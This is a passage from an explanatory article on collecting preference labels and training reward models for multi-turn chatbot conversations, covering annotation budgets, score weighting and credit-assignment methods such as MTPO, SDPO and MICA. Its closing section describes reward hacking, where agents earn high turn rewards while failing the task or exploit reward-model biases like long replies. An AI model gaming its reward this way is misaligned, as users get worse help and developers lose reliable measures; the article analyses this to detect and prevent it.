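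Li and colleagues added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from an existing dataset, trained a reward model on both, and compared it with one trained on the existing data alone. Each reward model chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn of a chatbot's three-turn conversations. The conversations guided by the new reward model won more often, and its advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%.

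The results are promising, but Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged which conversations were better, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. No people rated the results. Without a comparison against 31,000 extra pairs that differed only in the last reply, it is also unclear how much of the gain came from contrasts over several turns and how much from having more data. And because every bad conversation has the same basic fault, a reward model could learn to detect off-target answers but not repetition or a missing menu.

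#### Human and synthetic data for the same money

Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while a synthetic pair costs $0.01 for general helpfulness or $0.02 for summarisation. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and measured how often the models' replies beat reference replies.

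At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never did so on summarisation. Splitting $13,000 between the two generally worked worse than using the better one alone.

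Training on a small human dataset could make a model worse. One model won 41% of comparisons on summarisation before training, 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and 42% after training on 6,000. If the same is true of conversations, 1,350 labelled pairs might be too few to train a model on, however reliable the labels are, and would be better suited to testing.

The replies differed as well as the labels, so the study doesn't show that a model's preferences are better than people's. The researchers also trained each model to imitate the chosen replies before using the preferences, so better-written replies would have given the synthetic data an advantage even if the labels were equally good. A model judged the results, and the helpfulness conversations had only one to three turns, with a choice between two replies at the end. The comparison still has to be done for conversation-level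 preferences.

### Dividing up the 1,000 hours

For a text dataset of long conversations with a goal, a reasonable plan would be:

| Purpose | Labels | Pairs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Full detail from two annotators | 200 | 99 |
| Test set | One verdict from each of three annotators | 400 | 85 |
| Detailed training data | Full detail from one annotator | 1,000 | 247 |
| Main training data | Verdict, decisive turn and kind of fault from one annotator | 7,450 | 569 |

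The pilot should come first because its results can change the rest of the plan. If turn scores nearly always favour the conversation that annotators prefer overall, the builder can move the 247 hours for detailed labels to the short form and label about 3,200 pairs instead of 1,000. If a model judge does nearly as well as people on the test set, it can label further conversations, and annotators can spend their time on the pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the display order.

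## Training a reward model on the labels

A dataset with labels at both levels gives a developer several numbers for each conversation, but training needs a single score or preference. In the earlier dinner example, assistant A had a turn average of 3 and a conversation score of 1, while assistant B had 2.25 and 3. If the turn average has weight w and the conversation score has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

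A = 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w

B = 2.25w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 0.75w

With equal weights, B wins 2.63 to 2. A, which never produced a menu, wins only if w is above about 0.73, which means the turn average counts more than two and a half times as much as the conversation score.

### Fixed weights, learned weights and separate models

Fixed weights are easy to explain, but a score's stated weight can differ from its real influence, because an average over several turns usually varies less than a single score. Suppose turn averages in a dataset have a standard deviation of 0.3 and conversation scores have one of 0.9. With w at 0.5, conversation scores have three times as much influence on which conversation wins. Giving both scores equal influence would require a w of 0.75, but then A, the assistant that failed, would win by 2.5 to 2.44.

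Weights on sub-dimensions need the same care. In the earlier example of conversations X and Y, X had the higher total although it left out something critical. Y would have the higher total if helpfulness counted more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other four sub-dimensions. Whether helpfulness should count that much depends on what the chatbot is for, which can't be determined statistically.

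A developer can also learn the weights from annotators' overall preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, with the score now a weighted sum:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × difference in turn averages + b × difference in conversation scores)))

Suppose the best fit to a few hundred pairs is a = 1 and b = 1.2. A's turn average is 0.75 higher than B's and its conversation score is 2 lower, so the weighted sum is 0.75 − 2.4 = −1.65. The formula then predicts annotators will prefer A about 16% of the time.

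This works only if annotators gave their overall preferences independently of the scores. InterMT's annotators based their preferences on aggregated scores, so weights learned from those preferences would mostly recover the aggregation rule. The separate weights also mean little when two sub-dimension scores nearly always rise and fall together, because many ways of dividing the weight between them fit equally well. The predictions may still be good.

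In any weighted sum with positive weights, high scores can make up for low ones. To prevent a conversation with a failed task from winning, a developer can add a threshold, for example by ranking every conversation with a score below 2 behind all the others, which places A below B for any value of w.

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each level or sub-dimension and combine their scores. The developer can then change how much each score counts without retraining the reward models, and see which score is improving as the dialogue model trains. But the scores have no common scale, so one model's typical gap between two replies might be 0.5 and another's 5. For data selection, Zhang and colleagues handled this by dividing each model's gaps by a high quantile of their absolute values and capping the results at −1 and 1.

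*Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains agents for social tasks by giving every utterance a reward on several dimensions and combining the rewards in a weighted sum. The rewards for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge are auxiliary and support reaching the goal. The paper reports that scoring single utterances and using several dimensions were both critical for stable and effective training. It argues that an utterance in a social task can help in one respect and harm in another, whereas a step in mathematics is usually right or wrong.

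### Ratings and preferences as training targets

When the labels are ratings, the reward model is trained to predict the rating itself. If annotators gave a reply a 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.2, the error is typically the square of the difference, or 0.64. When the labels are preferences, training uses the Bradley-Terry error described earlier instead.

A reward model trained on the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected learns to give equally rated replies the same score, even when annotators preferred one of them. Training on the annotators' preferences avoids this. A developer can also weight each pair by the strength of the preference, so that a pair marked "much better" counts three times as much in training as one marked "slightly better".

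A reward model trained on ratings can still rank replies well, as the earlier RewardBench result for the helpfulness-only model showed. A developer who has both kinds of label can train on the ratings first, then on the preferences, and check on held-out pairs whether the second stage helps. Conversation-level ratings need a separate check because RewardBench mostly tests single replies.

### When sub-dimensions conflict

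Suppose reply A is more truthful than reply B, but B is more helpful. A dataset might contain the pair twice, once with A as the chosen reply and once with B. If the developer combines the pairs without their sub-dimension names, training on one copy raises the reward model's score for A relative to B, and training on the other lowers it.

Many researchers have argued that an overall preference can be divided into compatible parts, and Zhang and colleagues cite *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) as an example. But they found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of the samples in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

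Their measure of conflict, *preference divergence*, uses the separate reward models described above. For a pair labelled on one sub-dimension, the reward models for the other sub-dimensions each estimate how much better the chosen reply is on their own sub-dimension. The divergence is the negative sum of these gaps. In an invented example, the chosen reply is labelled as more helpful, and the estimated gaps for three other sub-dimensions are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1. The divergence is −0.9, so the other sub-dimensions largely support the label. If the gaps were −0.7, −0.5 and 0.2, the divergence would be +1.0, and the label would conflict with most of the others. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values.

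Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on different versions of the data. The table shows how often a model judge preferred each trained model's replies to GPT-4's, corrected for length. The selected and random subsets contain 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 50% of the HelpSteer pairs.

| Training data | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, overall preference | 20.0% | 10.0% |
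| All pairs, preference from the average of the sub-dimension ratings | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| All pairs, each labelled on one sub-dimension | 21.1% | 10.0% |
| Random subset | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Subset with the least conflict | 26.1% | 12.1% |

Averaging the sub-dimensions with equal weights worked better than using the overall preference on UltraFeedback but slightly worse on HelpSteer, so these results don't show which label is better. They show the benefit of selecting pairs more clearly. When the researchers raised the share of conflicting UltraFeedback pairs from 10% to 30%, the result fell from 21.1% to 16.4% with training on all pairs, but only from 26.1% to 24.7% with training on the selected subset. Training on the pairs with the most conflict made the model worse than it was before training.

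Zhang and colleagues attribute most conflicts to poor data rather than real trade-offs. That may be true of their datasets, but it is risky to assume the same of conversations. If we treat the turn average and the conversation score as two sub-dimensions, the dinner example is a conflict, and this method might discard it even though it could teach a model to settle on a menu. It is safer to send conflicting pairs back to annotators for an overall verdict, discard those where the conflict came from a mistake, and keep the rest with the new label.

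### InterMT's two losses

Chen and colleagues trained reward models, which they call judge models, separately on InterMT's turn-level and conversation-level preferences. A *prefix preference* compares two replies to the same conversation history. A *chain preference* compares two whole conversations that start from the same first question. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and r is the judge model's score:

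Prefix loss = −log σ(r(chosen reply, history) − r(rejected reply, history))

Chain loss = −log σ(r(chosen conversation, first question) − r(rejected conversation, first question))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The two losses have the same form and differ only in what the model scores. In the dinner example, a prefix pair could contain A's three themes and B's risotto, since both answer the opening message. The later replies can't form prefix pairs because their histories differ. The chain pair contains both conversations in full, and the model has to learn from one label that the missing menu outweighs four polished replies.

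Chen and colleagues also define the chain data so that the two conversations in a pair have different first replies. This excludes pairs that are identical until a late turn, even though they would give the clearest evidence about a particular reply. The chain model is therefore trained on pairs that may differ in almost everything after the first question.

#### Turn-level and conversation-level models

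Chen and colleagues found that modelling turn-level preferences captured human judgements better than modelling conversation-level preferences directly, which often failed to reflect those judgements, especially in long and complex conversations.

Several features of the experiment could have contributed to this. A chain label covers much more text than a prefix label, so each choice has more possible explanations. The models could process at most 8,192 tokens (words, parts of words, or pieces of pictures), so a long conversation with several pictures might not have fit. Training also left the image-processing part of the model unchanged, which may have made it harder to learn differences in style between pictures from separate turns. A text-only dataset would avoid the image problem but not the others.

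#### Transfer between the levels

The researchers also tested whether a model trained at one level could predict preferences at the other. Transfer worked in both directions, which they attribute to later questions usually depending on the intent of the first one. Transfer from conversations to turns was consistently easier than the reverse. They suggest that conversation-level preferences are more stable because they reflect a user's general tendencies, while turn-level preferences depend more on the immediate context.

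Another explanation is that turn-level labels are easier to predict, whatever a model has trained on. These invented accuracies show how that could happen:

| | Tested on turns | Tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on turns | 70% | 60% |
| Trained on conversations | 65% | 62% |

The model trained on conversations scores 65% on turns, five points below the model trained on turns. The model trained on turns scores 60% on conversations, only two points below the model trained on conversations. These gaps are a better measure of transfer than the raw scores, which also depend on how difficult each test is. Some transfer was also built into the labels, because the annotators used their turn annotations when judging conversations.

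#### More turns of training data

Chen and colleagues trained judge models on the first few turns of conversations and tested them on later turns. Accuracy on a given test turn improved as the training data covered more of the turns before it, but the benefit shrank for test turns further from the training turns. The researchers gave three reasons for this: the model struggles with long-term preferences, earlier turns lose relevance, and users' intentions change during a conversation.

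This comparison was fairly careful. The groups had the same amount of data and computation, so the models trained on more turns didn't have more examples to learn from, and the researchers repeated the experiment with different amounts of data. Still, they call the result a "scaling law", a term that usually refers to a formula tested over a wide range of sizes. Fewer than half of InterMT's conversations have five or more turns, so the data can support a trend over a few turns but not a prediction for turn 30.

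A preference dataset should include some conversations as long as those the chatbot will have. Training on three-turn conversations may help a reward model score responses at turn 4, but it is a poor substitute for data from turn 10.

#### What these experiments can establish

The judge models had 3 or 7 billion parameters. They were trained on 90% of the data and tested on the other 10%, and the two parts shared no opening questions. The results can therefore show that small models can learn patterns in InterMT's labels and apply them to new questions.

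These results don't show that turn-level labels are better for training in general. A larger model might follow a long conversation well enough to learn from chain preferences. The same team of annotators labelled the training and test data, so some of the accuracy may come from learning that team's habits. Predicting held-out labels is also easier than guiding a chatbot, because a chatbot in training can find replies that score well for the wrong reasons. A more convincing test would use text conversations with real users, judge models of several sizes, and equal annotation budgets for the two levels. Researchers would then train a chatbot with each judge model and ask people to compare the finished conversations.

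### Working out which turns earned the score

A conversation-level reward model gives one score for the whole conversation, but training has to adjust individual replies. If A loses to B in the dinner example, the simplest method makes all four of A's replies less likely, including its accurate answer about drinks. Over many conversations, such mistakes partly cancel out, because good replies also appear in conversations that win. But this takes a lot of data, and in longer conversations more replies could have caused the loss. Credit assignment methods try to estimate how much each reply contributed to the score.

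The main experiments compare several ways of doing this, but the training signal in all of them came from models, rules or checkable outcomes rather than from people judging conversations. The experiments can still show how to use a signal once it exists, though human labels may be less consistent than these signals.

#### Learning from whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue for comparing only finished conversations. In their example, a chatbot that lacks information can either answer at once or ask the user for details. A rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. Similarly, a car dealer's very high opening price may look like a mistake but could be part of a good strategy.

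MTPO scores a reply by how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred over one that a comparison model produced from the same opening. Suppose conversations in which the assistant first asks about allergies are preferred 60% of the time, and those in which it suggests a dish straight away are preferred 45% of the time. Training then makes the model more likely to ask about allergies, even if asking seemed less helpful at the time. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, as in ordinary RLHF.

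MTPO also doesn't need a single score for every conversation. Its goal is a model whose conversations people would prefer, on average, to those of any alternative. This goal makes sense even when preferences form a cycle like the one described earlier.

Shani and colleagues tested MTPO with T5, an older language model. In one task, a teacher guided a student through a random topic. Google's Gemini provided the simulated conversations, and the preferences were based on written principles for effective learning. MTPO clearly outperformed methods that treated each turn separately, and also did better than a multi-turn version of RLHF. In a second task, where a car dealer tried to get a high price, learning from preferences worked about as well as learning directly from the explicit reward. This is encouraging because preferences show only which conversation was better, not by how much. Neither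 task shows how many human comparisons the method would need.

#### Learning from segments

A middle way is to compare only the part of a conversation that made the difference. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *SDPO* using SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two agents with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete. GPT-4o scored each agent from 0 to 10 for reaching its goal and from −5 to 5 for the relationship. The researchers focused on these two measures because GPT-4o's scores on them closely matched human ratings.

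SDPO builds its training pairs in four steps:

1. It takes a conversation in which the agent scored below 7 for its goal, and GPT-4o finds a turn that mattered for the goal and could have gone better.
2. The agent continues the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best continuation becomes the good example if it scores higher than the original.
3. GPT-4o picks the segment of the good example that explains the higher score, leaving out turns such as closing pleasantries.
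4. The method takes a segment of the same length from the bad conversation and trains the agent on the two segments with a version of DPO.

SDPO uses segments of equal length so that a constant that is hard to calculate cancels out. DPO replaces the reward with a comparison between the trained model's probabilities and the original model's, plus this constant. In SDPO's version, each turn adds the same constant. If both segments have three turns, the constants cancel when we subtract one total from the other. If one segment has five turns and the other has seven, two constants remain.

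The table compares SDPO with other methods that started from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate GPT-4-turbo's conversations. The last column averages the goal and relationship scores over three conversation partners.

| Method | What each pair compares | Goal score, talking to itself | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 7.81 | 5.16 |
| DPO | Single replies | 7.95 | 5.34 |
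| ETO | Whole conversations | 8.29 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | Whole conversations | 8.28 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | Segments | 8.56 | 5.63 |

The comparison between SDPO and DPO is the most informative, because DPO used the first differing turn of the same pairs. SDPO also included the turns that followed, which raised the average by 0.29. ETO and DMPO used new conversations sampled from the beginning, so their lower scores could come from different data as well as the longer comparison. A conversation sampled from the beginning may also score higher only because the other agent was more cooperative.

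The differences are modest, and Ma and colleagues report a single test run, although they found the scores numerically stable. SDPO also came first with a second model, Mistral. GPT-4o found the errors, chose the segments and scored the final conversations, so an agent may have learned some of GPT-4o's own preferences. If people label the data, the decisive turn they mark on the short form suggested earlier could replace GPT-4o's error detection.

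#### Giving each turn its own reward

When a task provides feedback at every turn, a developer can reward each one separately. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, compared three ways of placing the rewards. Suppose an agent answering a factual question gets one point for finding the right page at turn 2 and one for the correct answer at turn 4:

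| Where the rewards go | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything added at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each reward at its own turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows contain the same points, but the turns get different credit. Reinforcement learning usually credits a turn with the rewards that follow from it. If all the points arrive at the end, every turn gets credit for both, but if each point arrives at its own turn, turns 3 and 4 get credit only for the correct answer, because the agent had already found the page.

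The first experiment used two turns, one for a search and one for the answer, with rewards from the search tool and from matching the known answer. The baseline, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same question and gives every word in an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt's total reward compares with the others. With rewards for the final answer only, the trained agent stopped using the search tool and answered no questions correctly. Adding all the rewards at the end gave 33% accuracy, and giving each reward at its own turn raised this to 50%.

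This version of the method becomes impractical for long conversations because it needs several continuations from every turn. With four samples per turn and six turns, it requires 4⁵, or 1,024, complete attempts for each question. For longer searches, Wei and colleagues used PPO, in which a second model learns to predict future rewards. A language model judged the quality of each turn. Rewarding every turn rather than only the final answer raised the average share of correct answers across seven sets of questions from 43.2% to 44.7%.

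That gain is much smaller, although training was also more stable. Turn rewards may matter most when training on outcomes alone is failing. Using rewards from simple rules, the method also achieved the highest success rate in Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the game unwinnable. But most advice and emotional support lacks the definite solutions that search questions and puzzles have.

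#### Mixing immediate and later effects

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies turn-level rewards to emotional support. A simulated user starts with three kinds of unmet need, roughly for understanding, emotional warmth and encouragement, each tracked by a number. A model judge updates the numbers after every reply, and the researchers use them to calculate how far the user is from having all needs met. The reward for a reply is the reduction in that distance.

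Suppose the distance starts at 10 and goes to 7, then 8, then 3. The three replies earn rewards of 3, −1 and 5. The second reply earns a negative reward, but it may have raised a painful subject that made the progress at turn 3 possible. MICA therefore gives each reply two kinds of credit, one for its own reward and one for the total from that turn onward. The second reply's own reward is −1, but its total is about 3.8, because MICA counts a reward one turn later at 95% of its value.

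The two values also need different comparisons. MICA compares a reply's total with the totals at the same turn in other conversations that began the same way, because totals change systematically over a conversation. It compares the immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all turns in the group, then averages the two results. Unlike the branching version of turn-level rewards, this needs no extra conversations.

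The GRPO baseline used the sum of the same rewards, which in the example is 3 − 1 + 5 = 7. This sum equals the starting distance minus the final distance because the distances in between cancel out, so the GRPO reward measured only the user's overall progress. Another baseline, REINFORCE++, used each reply's immediate reward but not its later effects. The table shows scores on EMPA, a benchmark for supportive conversations.

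| Model | Before training | Total for the conversation | Immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Every model improved when training included information about where progress happened, and improved further when it also included later effects. This is good evidence for using both levels, because all the methods had the same source of rewards and the same number of training conversations. Gains of this size may not carry over to real users, because the training environment was adapted from EMPA and a model could do well by learning what this scoring scheme rewards. On two other tests of emotional understanding, Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2.7 and 1.3 points.

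Zhang and colleagues also replaced the judge used in training with two other models. The final EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points, so the results don't depend on one particular model. But the judges could all make the same errors about what comforts people, and detecting those errors would require people's own ratings.

For human-labelled conversations, MICA's approach suggests asking annotators after each turn how close the user is to the goal, instead of how good the reply was. A has made no progress towards a menu after four turns, so it would earn almost nothing, while B would earn most of its reward for committing to the risotto. Annotators can often check progress against the opening request.

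### Adding multi-turn pairs to ordinary training data

A developer can improve conversations without solving credit assignment by adding more preference pairs that include earlier turns. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took a single request, had GPT-4.1 write related or paraphrased requests to go before it, and had models answer them all. They combined these conversations with others in which a model played both user and assistant.

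Each preference pair consisted of a stronger and a weaker model's replies to the final request, with the stronger model's reply marked as chosen. For example, GPT-4.1's reply was always marked as chosen over GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and nobody checked the individual pairs. These are turn-level preferences, since both replies follow the same conversation history and the label doesn't cover the earlier replies.

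One test of how earlier turns affect a model's replies has the model answer the same request with and without them. A judge compares the two replies, and a score of 50% means that the history did no harm on average. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, scored 35.0% after preference training without multi-turn pairs. Adding 20,000 conversations raised this to 44.2%. Its score on single-turn requests also rose, from 42.8% to 44.7%.

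Training the model to imitate 10,000 multi-turn conversations raised the result from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 81.3% to 76.7% and on a knowledge test from 66.7% to 61.4%. Preference training barely changed accuracy on either test. Graf and colleagues suspect that imitation depends more than preference training on the quality of the model that wrote the data.

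These results support including a modest share of pairs with conversation history, even when most of the data are single-turn. They don't show that the model learned to manage a whole conversation. Every request in the benchmark makes sense without the earlier ones, so the benchmark tests whether a model gets distracted by the history more than whether it remembers details from it, such as a nut allergy. GPT-4.1 was also the judge and one of the writers of the chosen replies. Pairs of complete conversations that go wrong in different ways, such as those the MUSIC method described earlier generates, would cover more of what these pairs leave out.

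### When better turns make a worse conversation

Training a chatbot only to maximise turn scores does little to reward finishing a task. Assistant A earned a 3 for each of its replies by answering the latest question attractively. A model trained on those scores could learn to keep offering attractive options, which would continue to raise its scores while making users wait longer for a menu.

Wei and colleagues found something similar in their search experiments. They tested a version of PPO that splits each search into turns and treats every turn as an independent training example. The table shows the average share of correct final answers.

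| Rewards | Trained on complete searches | Trained on separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| Final answer and each turn | 44.7% | 29.3% |

Adding turn rewards helped slightly when the model learned from complete searches but lowered accuracy when it learned from separate turns. Agents trained on separate turns often earned high rewards for individual turns but failed to answer the question. The turn rewards were therefore harmful only when training did not connect a turn to what came after it.

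A test set of existing conversations can't reliably reveal this problem, because replies that exploit a weakness in the reward model may appear only during training. Tests with a fixed history, like the one in *TURNWISE*, can't reveal it either, because the chatbot never continues a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies.

The check has to use new, complete conversations between the chatbot being trained and users who can respond to it. At regular intervals, the developer pairs these with conversations from the original model that start from the same request, and asks annotators which one served the user better. The annotators should not see or give any turn scores. An invented training run might look like this:

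| Training steps | Average turn score | Conversations won against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 500 | 2.6 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 54% |
| 1,500 | 2.9 | 43% |

The developer would keep the last version based on the turn scores, but the conversation-level results favour the version at 500 steps. With 400 pairs at each check, the fall from 58% to 54% could easily be chance, but the fall to 43% could not. At the assumed 255 seconds per verdict, each check would take about 28 hours and cost around $270 in wages.

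If the conversation results fall while the turn scores rise, the developer should read the conversations that lost before changing the weights on the two scores. Giving the conversation score more weight will help if the chatbot is neglecting the user's goal. If the chatbot is instead exploiting a fault in the turn-level reward model, such as a bias toward long replies, it is better to label new pairs that expose the fault and retrain that model.
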